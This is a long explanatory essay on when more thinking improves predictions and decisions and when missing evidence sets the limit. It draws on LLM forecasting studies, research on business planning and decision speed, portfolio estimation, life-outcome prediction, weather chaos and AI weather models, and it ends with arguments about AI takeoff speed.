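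CRPS can reveal errors that don't show up in the score for a single yes-or-no question. Suppose two models each give a 90% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases a day. One model's forecast ranges up to 5,000 and the other's up to 5 million. They get the same Brier score on the 1,000-case question, but if the epidemic peaks at 2,000, the second model gets a far worse CRPS.

More capable models recognized the growth more accurately and extended it further, which raised the top of their forecast ranges without changing the bottom much. In forecasts from a strategy game, the models that scored worse on CRPS at long range scored better on yes-or-no questions. Forecasting tests that ask only yes-or-no questions, including ForecastBench, would therefore not reveal the problem.

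Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. They chose those cases because the growth later stopped, so the results can't show how often the problem arises in practice. Their measles data are more informative because they cover every American measles season from 1928 to 1962. More capable models were better at forecasting cases two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse at 16 weeks (−0.42).

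Whether the more capable models did worse depends on how the score treats large errors. In the measles forecasts, most models set the tops of their ranges too low, and the more capable models came closer to the right level on average. They scored worse because their upper estimates were sometimes far too high in seasons with few cases. A hospital planning for the worst might still prefer their forecasts.

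More thinking didn't fix the models' forecasting errors. Merrill and colleagues repeated some of the measles forecasts with extended reasoning turned on in three strong models. GPT-5.1's error fell by roughly 8–16% at 8 and 12 weeks but by only about 4% at 16 weeks, and the other two models' errors hardly changed.

Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed results. The more capable models forecast COVID-19 better when given the country and starting date, though they may have recalled the course of the pandemic from their training data. Naming the data didn't help with hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models almost always identified the crisis when asked about it directly.

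While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize them. It followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Nobody could have told from the price series when a reform would come, but the model gave far too little weight to a possibility it had already raised.

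## Does longer planning improve strategic decisions?

Researchers can score a forecaster on hundreds of questions, but a company seldom makes a decision as large as entering a new market or merging with a rival. The results may take years to appear, and by then they also reflect competitors, the economy and luck. Nobody can observe how the company would have done if its managers had thought for another month.

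Companies that plan a lot differ in other ways from companies that don't. A profitable company can afford a planning department, while one running out of cash may skip planning. Good managers may plan carefully and also run everything else well. Planners could therefore outperform other companies even if planning achieved nothing. The paper *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* also points out that there is little research on how chief executives actually make strategy.

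### Organizations that plan do somewhat better

Strategic planning usually means a formal process in which managers analyze the organization and its surroundings, set goals and write a plan for reaching them. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations between planning and performance from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27).

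The relationship between planning and performance is modest. If both follow a bell curve, about 57% of organizations that plan more than average also perform better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Much depended on how researchers measured performance. The correlation was highest when they asked whether organizations had achieved their goals, and about 0.36 lower when they measured efficiency. Part of this gap may arise because an organization with a written plan knows what counts as success and can set targets it expects to reach. Whether an organization was public or private, or American or not, made little difference.

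Most of the studies used a single survey to measure both planning and performance. A manager who is proud of the organization may rate both highly, which creates a correlation even if planning has no effect. Studies that used more than one source of data found correlations about 0.16 lower, which is a lot when the average is 0.23. The average may also be too high because studies that found no relationship went unpublished. George and colleagues ran two statistical tests for this problem, and only one detected it.

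In these studies, comprehensive planning, in which managers examine many options before choosing, is the closest to longer deliberation. It correlated with performance about as strongly as formal planning did, though only six of the studies measured it. None of these measures shows what happens when managers spend longer on the same facts. Formal planning normally includes studying customers and competitors, so organizations that plan more have often gathered more information too.

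A larger meta-analysis by Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022), *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, covers 183 samples and also finds a positive correlation. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), the correlation has been stable over time and is larger for manufacturers than for other companies. The extra samples make chance a less likely explanation, but they can't show how much of the correlation comes from planning.

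### Fast decisions in a fast-changing industry

Other researchers have studied how long companies take to decide. If thinking longer greatly improved strategic decisions, companies that decide slowly should generally do better.

For *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Eisenhardt interviewed the top managers of eight American microcomputer companies in 1984 and 1985, when the industry's technology and competition were changing rapidly. She traced one or two major decisions at each company, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. Four companies took six weeks to four months per decision, and the other four took 6 to 18 months.

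The fast companies used more information than the slow ones, and the information was of a different kind. Their managers tracked orders, cash, stock levels, engineering progress and competitors' moves weekly, and often daily. They held an average of 2.5 operations meetings a week, compared with one at the slow companies. When a big decision came up, they already had much of the evidence they needed.

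Managers at Omicron (company names are pseudonyms) spent about six months forecasting technical trends. They took a year to decide whether to change strategy and another six months to choose a new one. One of them concluded, "You don't know any more even though you wait." The remark fits a period when managers keep discussing a decision but learn little relevant to it.

The fast companies also considered more options, usually three or four at once. Each slow company considered two, and three of the four turned to the second only after the first had failed. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on one product idea for most of a year before his colleagues rejected it. Comparing several options quickly seems to have been more useful than examining one at length, perhaps because a plan's weaknesses are easier to see when the plan is compared with an alternative.

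Eisenhardt measured the time from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act, so the slow companies' extra months include office politics, procrastination and other work as well as thought. At Presidential, everybody had to agree, and the argument ended only when several opponents of the proposal left the company. Alpha's chief executive finally chose a different product, without consulting anyone, because the annual meeting was less than a month away.

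The fast companies did much better afterwards than the slow ones. Forefront's sales tripled in the following year, while Presidential's fell by 30% and Neutron went bankrupt. Two of the fast companies had been losing money at the time of the study, so success alone doesn't explain their speed. Still, Eisenhardt herself calls the evidence on performance "tenuous". She studied only eight companies, and she used the same cases to develop her explanations and to support them.

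### Where speed helps and where it hurts

Later studies gave mixed results. Judge and Miller found in 1991 that companies that considered many options at once decided faster in every kind of industry they studied. But companies that decided quickly performed better only in fast-changing industries.

Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decisions predicted later growth and profit. Measuring speed before performance makes it less likely that success caused the speed, but a third factor, such as managerial ability, could still explain both.

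Other researchers have found the opposite. In 2005 Daniel Forbes reported that new companies making strategic decisions quickly were less likely to survive. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) followed an internet start-up, which eventually went bankrupt, for 19 months and described how an emphasis on fast decisions can create a need for still faster ones.

In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) surveyed 117 British companies, most with between 50 and 250 employees, to try to reconcile these findings. At each company, one senior manager described how quickly the team had made a recent decision and what the market was like, and another rated how well the decision had turned out. Using two people reduces the risk that one manager's optimism biases every answer.

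Across all 117 decisions, speed had no clear relationship with quality. In fast-changing markets, faster decisions got better ratings when there was plenty of room to grow, but worse ratings when the market was hostile and one mistake could ruin the company. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that a company can correct a bad decision in a growing market but may not be able to in a hostile one.

How thoroughly the team had collected and analyzed relevant information was the strongest predictor of decision quality in the survey, even after the researchers took speed into account. But this measure combines gathering information with thinking about it, and managers may remember a successful decision as more thorough than it was. The researchers also surveyed each company only once, so they can't establish that either thoroughness or speed caused the better results.

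Shepherd and colleagues also explain why a slow company sometimes benefits when a rival moves quickly. Often a company can find out whether customers want a product only by selling it. Once one company tries, its competitors can watch how customers respond before they commit any money. A company that gains this way has benefited from waiting, even if its managers spent none of that time thinking about the decision.

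### Teaching entrepreneurs to test their ideas

A randomized trial can separate the effect of a decision method from the skill of the managers who use it, which surveys can't do. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* describes the first such trial, in which Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues collected data on 116 Italian start-ups 16 times over about a year.

Every start-up received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. One randomly chosen group of entrepreneurs also learned to work more like scientists by setting out why their idea should succeed, predicting how it would perform and rigorously testing those predictions.

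Suppose someone wants to sell weekly meal boxes to students. A founder without the extra training might ask some friends, hear that they like the idea and rent a kitchen. A founder with the training would first work out what has to be true for the business to succeed, perhaps that at least 15 of every 100 students will pay a £5 deposit. The founder would then decide to drop the idea if fewer than 30 of 200 students paid, and only after that offer them the boxes.

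Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) later combined four randomized trials covering 759 firms. Entrepreneurs who had learned the scientific approach were more likely to abandon their ideas, and they tended to make a few radical changes to their business instead of none or many. An earlier version of the paper reports that the approach improved results overall. The researchers explain in *The science of navigating business uncertainty* that the estimated effects were similar across the trials and depended on how far entrepreneurs adopted the method.

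Abandoning an idea can be a success even though it earns no revenue. A founder who drops a meal-box business after a week of collecting deposits avoids spending a year and a bank loan on it. A study that measured only the sales of surviving businesses would miss this benefit.

These trials are better evidence for gathering the right facts than for thinking longer. In the first trial, both groups had the same number of general training sessions, and the researchers didn't tell either group to spend more time on its decisions. The trained group differed in that it made predictions that customers could prove wrong. Deliberation helped because the founders used it to decide which evidence to look for.

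Deliberation may also have contributed more directly. The researchers propose two explanations for their results. One is that entrepreneurs searched more efficiently and so had better information. The other is "methodic doubt", a greater awareness that their own theory might be wrong. In the earlier version of the paper, they concluded from the number of changes firms made that doubt had the larger effect. If so, some of the benefit came from treating the same evidence more cautiously. Reasoning better in this way doesn't necessarily take more time.

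### A calculation that needs 250 years of data

Choosing investments is a cleaner case because the reasoning is a solved mathematical problem. If an investor knows the expected return of every asset, how much each return varies and how the returns move together, a computer can almost instantly find the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Mean-variance optimization, as this method is called, dates from the 1950s.

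The investor doesn't know those numbers and has to estimate them from past returns. With 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances (one for each pair of assets), for a total of 350 numbers. With 50 assets, the total is 1,325.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the simple rule of dividing money equally among all the assets. They used seven sets of real returns and chose each portfolio without using the returns on which it would be judged. Several models included corrections for estimation errors, but none of the 14 consistently beat equal weights on return relative to risk or on the amount of trading required.

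They then calculated how much data the basic model and its extensions would need to outperform equal weights. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they found that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, while investors commonly use about ten years.

A rough calculation shows why ten years is too little. Suppose an asset's annual return typically differs from its long-run average by 20 percentage points, and each year is independent of the others. The average over n years then has a standard error of 20/√n points:

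- After 10 years, it is 6.3 points.
- After 250 years, it is 1.3 points.

If one asset's true average return is 8% a year and another's is 6%, ten years of data will often rank them in the wrong order. A portfolio optimizer magnifies this error because it treats the estimates as exact. It puts the most money into assets with high past returns, many of which were lucky.

More computing power wouldn't fix this, because the computer already solves the equations exactly and the errors are in the inputs. Waiting isn't realistic either, since few companies last 250 years, and those that do are unlikely to remain the same kind of investment.

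Thinking can still help an investor choose a method that needs fewer facts. Expected returns are especially hard to estimate, so some investors ignore them and look for the portfolio with the lowest variance. DeMiguel and colleagues' result depends on the assets and models they studied, so it doesn't prove that nobody can beat equal weights. But Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

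### What waiting is worth

Most strategic decisions don't require 250 years of data, and the missing fact may arrive within months. The value of waiting for it is the value of the information minus what is lost by delaying.

Suppose a project costs £100 and will pay either £180 or £40 with equal probability. A company that invests now would receive £110 on average, for an expected profit of £10.

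Now suppose the company can wait a year and find out which payment it would get. It will invest only if the payment is £180, which gives a profit of £80 half the time, or £40 on average. Discounted at 10% for the year's delay, that is worth £36.36 today. Waiting makes the opportunity more than three times as valuable because it lets the company avoid the bad outcome.

If the company has already made the best use of its evidence, further analysis has no mistake to correct. The probability therefore stays at 50% if the company spends the year on analysis and no news arrives. Investing at the end of the year is still worth £10 at that point, or £9.09 today, so the delay loses 91p in addition to the cost of the analysis.

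| What the company does | Value today |
|---|---|
| Invests now | £10.00 |
| Analyzes for a year without news, then invests | £9.09 |
| Waits a year and learns the result before deciding | £36.36 |
| Waits a year for a test that is right 80% of the time | £23.64 |
| Waits a year to learn the result, with a 50% chance that a rival takes the opportunity first | £18.18 |

Even an unreliable test is valuable here. A favorable result raises the chance of the high payment to 80%, which gives investing an expected profit of £52. An unfavorable result lowers the chance to 20%, and the company does not invest.

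The last row shows why waiting can be worse than investing now in fast-changing industries. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds about 72%. The computer companies Eisenhardt studied may sometimes have faced a risk that high, since a product that was a year late could have no market left.

Waiting also loses its value when the news wouldn't change the decision. If the project paid either £180 or £120, the company would invest in both cases. Investing now would be worth £50, and waiting a year to learn the result would reduce that to £45.45.

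Finally, the example assumes that the news will arrive whatever the company does, which is often untrue. If the company doesn't know whether customers will buy a new product, it could wait ten years and learn nothing unless a rival launched something similar. A small experiment is then the better choice. Suppose a £10 pilot would reveal the result immediately. The company could expect to make £40 from the right decision, or £30 after paying for the pilot. That is less than the £36.36 from waiting for free news, but the company wouldn't lose a year or give a rival time to move first.

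### Planning before the news arrives

When the important facts are missing, managers can't work out which outcome will happen, but they can still use planning to decide in advance what they would do in each case.

Two of the fast companies in Eisenhardt's study pursued several options at once. One of them, Zap, needed money, so its managers negotiated with several possible partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. When their preferred partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly reached a deal with the second choice. The decision took three months. The managers also agreed on milestones that would trigger the share sale later.

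Managers at Triumph planned for the worst outcome of every major decision, a practice one of them called "knowing your way out". While choosing a new strategy, they also prepared to sell the company's technology in case the strategy failed.

Presidential had no such plan. It spent nine months on one product option, and when that collapsed, its managers needed another five months to find a new one. They could have done at least some of that work earlier, when it wouldn't have delayed anything.

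The project example gives a rough idea of what this preparation is worth. Suppose good news arrives after a year. A company with a plan can invest immediately, so its opportunity is worth £36.36 today. A company without one needs another year to find suppliers and hire staff, which reduces the value to £33.06, so the plan is worth only about £3. But if there is a 50% chance that a rival will take the market during the extra year, the unprepared company's opportunity is worth just £16.53, and the plan is worth almost £20.

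Managers can plan this way without a better forecast, since the probability of good news is 50% whether they plan or not. But they need to keep their preparations separate from their estimates. Like Tetlock's experts with their scenarios, managers who have spent a month planning for a merger may start to believe it will happen.

The amount of preparation should also depend on how many outcomes are plausible. A company can prepare for both outcomes if there are only two, but if there are hundreds, most of the plans will never be used. Managers may then do better to arrange resources that help in many situations, such as spare cash, a line of credit or staff who can switch roles quickly. Zap's backup credit, for example, would have been useful whichever negotiation failed.

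## How can a true limit be told apart from a lack of skill?

Managers at Omicron, a computer company that took a year to decide whether to change its strategy, concluded that waiting had taught them nothing. Perhaps the facts they needed didn't exist yet, or perhaps a better strategist could have found the answer in a week with the same information. A graph of the managers' accuracy against their thinking time would be flat in either case, so it couldn't show which explanation was right.

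Forecasting scores can show that an error floor is low, but not that it is high. If a forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.15 over many questions, the floor for those questions is probably no higher than 0.15, because that forecaster has reached it. But no number of failed attempts to beat 0.15 proves that the floor isn't 0.10 or zero. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, none of which is conclusive.

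| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Many different methods reach the same score | A new method won't help much | All the methods had too few examples, or shared an assumption |
| The same reasoner gives the same answer every time | Little of the error is noise | The reasoner repeats the same mistake |
| A stronger reasoner does no better on the same evidence | The weaker one had used the evidence well | Both have the same blind spot |
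| The same reasoner does better with more evidence | Facts were missing | Better reasoning might have helped too |

Agreement between repeated runs is the weakest of these signs, because the runs can all make the same mistake. On 45% of a set of hard questions, all eight of Claude Opus's forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Testing a stronger reasoner is most informative when it does better with the same information. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat its predecessor when both used identical research summaries, so the older model can't have reached the lowest error possible with that information.

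### 160 teams and the same families

The 2017 Fragile Families Challenge was a large test of whether different methods would converge. It used data from a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times, from a child's birth to age 15. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers received the data up to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

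Some of the 160 teams built small models from social theory, while others began with many variables, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*.

The organizers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared error with the error from predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from always predicting the average)

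R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best R² for school grades was 0.19, meaning the best model's squared error was only 19% lower than that of guessing the average. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that even the best entries only modestly beat a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

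This looks like a true limit, but *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three explanations that researchers have discussed: the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, scientists may misunderstand child development, or the sample may have been too small for machine learning. The teams' agreement can't rule out too small a sample, because they all had the same one.

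### Why the predictions failed

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) divide squared error into two parts. Irreducible error, which is the error floor, is the variation in outcomes among children who look identical in the data. Learning error, which better reasoning could remove, is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average outcome for such children.

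Learning error can be large even with good methods. The teams had 12,942 variables but only 2,121 children whose grades they could learn from. Just 20 yes-or-no variables allow more than a million combinations, or about 500 for every child. Recording more about each family would lower the irreducible error, but a model would then have to learn more from the same number of children.

Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades. The names below are pseudonyms, and grades run from 1 to 4.

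- Bella's father died after the age-9 survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school.
- Charles attended an online school from his basement for one term and often played video games there. His grades averaged 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15, and they recovered when his mother moved him back upstairs.
- Lola had an elderly neighbor who got her ready for school every morning, which the survey didn't record. She averaged 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.
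- Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact, they physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out. She averaged 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

Charles's term in the basement hadn't happened yet when he was 9, so the only way to learn about it was to wait. But an interviewer could have found out about Lola's neighbor or Hennessey's fights with her mother at the time, so the error from missing facts like these is irreducible only for someone limited to the survey's answers.

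The interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source. It is easy to find a reason for bad grades after learning about them, and many children who lose a parent still do well. The researchers also didn't find a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. The winning models' median advantage over a single-variable model was 0.01.

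Even the successful predictions needed few facts. Cantrell and colleagues predicted teenagers' heights with an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only a child's sex and height ranking at age 9 did equally well.

These results make it less likely that the teams in 2017 overlooked an easy improvement. They don't show how well a much stronger reasoner would do, because Cantrell and colleagues deliberately used standard methods like those in the Challenge. The researchers say that the performance of newer methods, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, is an open question.

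Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a much larger set of government records. The survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A researcher with only the records might have spent years refining models and concluded that births were inherently hard to predict.

### How far will a post spread?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used far more data, 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015. They tried to predict how many times people would share a link, using only information available before each post.

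Facts about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had shared the user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. That sharing history alone did almost as well as all the variables together.

Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that luck causes much of the remaining error. But their variables measured little of a post's content beyond its topic and source, so they could all have left out how funny or shocking it was. The study also predates language models that could read and judge the posts. The best known score had already risen once, from an R² of about 0.34 in an earlier study with fewer variables.

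The researchers therefore also built a simulated network of seven million users, in which they knew all the rules. They started a post from the same user 1,000 times, with the same chance of spreading, and measured how much the results varied. That variation measures the floor directly, because only luck differs between runs.

When all posts were equally infectious, predictions made with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions had an R² of 0.93. R² fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, probably because the most infectious posts only sometimes spread very widely. Small errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered R².

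The simulation shows that luck alone could keep predictions well short of perfect. The researchers call it a dramatic simplification of reality, so it can't show where the limit is for Twitter itself. They also note that waiting until a post has begun to spread greatly improves forecasts.

### What precision buys in a chaotic system

Researchers can estimate the limit of weather forecasting from how the atmosphere behaves, without relying on anyone's failure to beat it. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny errors in measuring its starting state keep growing, and even a perfect model's forecast eventually goes wrong.

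Suppose the starting error is e, errors double every d days, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts for:

T = d × log₂(E/e) days

If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise delay the failure by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Delaying it another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. More thought about the same measurements would add nothing once the model was perfect.

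In the real atmosphere, each improvement in measurement may extend the forecast by less than the one before, because very small errors seem to grow faster than large ones. Suppose the first improvement adds two days, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain can then never reach four days, however precise the measurements become. Meteorologists call this faster growth of tiny errors the butterfly effect.

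The traditional limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is about two weeks. It goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Edward Lorenz's 1969 work on the butterfly effect reinforced it. In 2019 another group estimated that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

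### An AI model that tracked the weather for a month

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the weather that followed, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020.

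The adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error at ten days than ordinary GraphCast forecasts. A smaller set of forecasts, fitted to 32 days of weather, kept some skill for 33 days. The adjustments were typically no larger than the errors in ordinary weather measurements. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

Nobody can forecast this way in practice, because the method requires data on the later weather. The improvement might also come from a wrong starting state cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

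In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this explanation. For 36 dates, they compared adjusting the starting conditions with leaving them alone and adjusting GraphCast instead:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, separately for each day | 87% |

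Changing either one works about equally well, so a good fit can't show that the original starting conditions were wrong. A model with enough freedom to adjust may just be fitting the known answer. Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their earlier result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

AI weather models may also be a poor guide to this limit because they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average influence of those processes but not the rapid error growth they cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

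Leaving out the butterfly effect may help ordinary forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps showed error growth more like the butterfly effect, but stayed useful for only two days. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

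Vonich and Hakim argued in 2025 that their forecasts followed real weather, and that small errors may therefore affect large weather patterns less than theory suggests. Their later doubts weaken that argument but do not prove the traditional limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the limit as still extensively debated.

### Does chaos limit any intelligence?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits how good any intelligence can get at some skills. His example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* is a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce.

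An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ meters, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces, which is enough to determine whether the ball hits or misses a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the starting position much more precisely without making the ball's speed less certain. The limit follows from geometry and physics, so it would hold for a superintelligence too.

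Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more generally, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that intelligence has diminishing returns when uncertainty grows exponentially, because better predictions are impossible and plans that depend on them will fail. They think this may also apply to some human behavior, although they accept that nobody knows how much of what the brain does is chaotic.

The argument covers exact predictions, but many useful predictions aren't exact. Heninger and Johnson themselves point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems, such as how often it rains in July, are often predictable.

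In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It performed about as well as the leading European physics-based system and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This doesn't break the two-week limit, because that limit applies to details the model doesn't predict.

Other critics reply that an agent can often control what it can't predict. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which swings chaotically but stays upright if vibrated fast enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that people cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes.

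Pinball shows how control can work. If a player could nudge the ball back to within 0.1 mm of its planned path after every bounce, the error would reach only 0.5 mm before the next nudge. Without the nudges, it would exceed 6 cm after four bounces. Real experts use a simpler method, which Heninger also describes. They catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, so it spends little time where its path is chaotic.

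Control of this kind still needs information. The player has to see where the ball is after each bounce to correct its path. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes the same point about weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their actions daily. Opponents who respond quickly can also undo small interventions. Steering replaces one long forecast with many short ones, each based on new evidence, so an agent cannot do it by thinking alone.

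Heninger's argument therefore proves that some predictions are impossible, but not that a superintelligence would be only slightly more capable than people. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that humans face the same chaos and have still achieved a great deal. How much more is possible depends on how many predictable patterns people have yet to find, which can't be worked out from chaos theory.

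### When would a limit be final?

Some supposed limits were really limits of a method. An earlier estimate suggested that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but today's AI models learn from about 40 years and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, the old estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a past day that closely matched the present one, but neural networks don't need such a match.

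Other limits have moved by less. The Madden-Julian Oscillation is a large weather pattern that travels slowly across the tropics, and it is hard to predict three to four weeks ahead even with the best computer models. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) reports that using AI to correct the forecasts of three existing systems added two to eight days of useful prediction. The measurements going into those forecasts hadn't changed, so the systems had not reached the limit set by their measurements.

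Anyone who claims that a limit is final first has to specify what is being predicted, from which evidence and how far ahead. A two-week limit may hold for the path of a storm but not for a month's average temperature. A limit on predictions from a survey with four possible answers doesn't apply to someone who can interview the family.

The best evidence of a true limit is a known process that produces the uncertainty, as with the shuffled deck and the pinball calculation. Where nobody knows the process well enough, researchers can compare cases that start with the same facts and measure how much the outcomes differ. Martin and colleagues could do this in their simulation, but no two families will match on all 12,942 variables.

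Without a known process or matching cases, researchers can only make it more plausible that a limit is real. They can give the same evidence to stronger reasoners, and they can add examples until performance stops improving. They can also hide an artificial pattern in the data and check that their methods find it, since a method that misses a planted pattern could miss a real one.

Even passing all of these tests wouldn't prove that a limit is a true one, because no team or available AI model could predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator without its starting key, however many examples they had.

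## What do arguments about takeoff speed assume about thinking time?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many who expect a fast takeoff base their argument on the fact that computers can already read and write much faster than people. Whether they are right depends partly on how much a fast thinker can achieve before it needs new facts.

### From fast thinking to fast progress

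The argument goes back to I. J. Good, the statistician who also proved that free evidence can't have negative expected value. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* recounts.

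That reasoning leaves open how long each step would take. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) what an AI would gain by using its thinking to improve itself. Suppose a year of work makes an AI 50% more productive. If each further 50% gain takes the same amount of work, the improved AI will finish the second in eight months and the third in just over five. Any number of such steps would fit into three years, unless a physical limit stopped them. But if each step takes twice as much work as the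 one before, the second takes 16 months and the third 21, so progress slows. Yudkowsky leaned towards fast growth but called the size of the returns an open problem.

Together, these ideas make an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems will do AI research at least as well as the best human researchers.
2. They will think much faster than people.
3. Research will speed up nearly as much as thinking does, because the AI systems can work out most of what they need from facts they already have.
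4. Each improvement will speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the next one slows it down.

The argument concludes that AI will soon go from human ability to far beyond it. Only the third premise depends on high returns to extra thinking about the same evidence. If a project takes ten months of thinking and two months of experiments, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project less than six times faster. Bostrom recognized this difficulty. He wrote that the outside world would seem to move in slow motion to such a fast mind, so it would prefer to work with digital objects.

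### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky defended something close to the third premise in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, a civilization of very intelligent people lives in a computer simulation and thinks far faster than its programmers. The civilization receives a few images from the programmers' world, years apart, and works out much of that world's physics from them. Yudkowsky adds that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame.

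The story illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky decided what the images contained. The apple is a better test. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory give predictions for the apple's fall that differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is too small for any webcam to record. A perfect reasoner might think of general relativity, but nothing it could measure in the three frames would favor that theory over Newton's. Yudkowsky grants that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis.

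Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915. Faster thinking could have produced the theory years earlier, and anyone who had it could have checked it against existing records of Mercury's orbit. But to measure how far the Sun bends starlight, astronomers needed a total eclipse, which faster thinking could not have made come sooner. They got their first useful photographs in 1919.

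### Plans for a world nobody can predict

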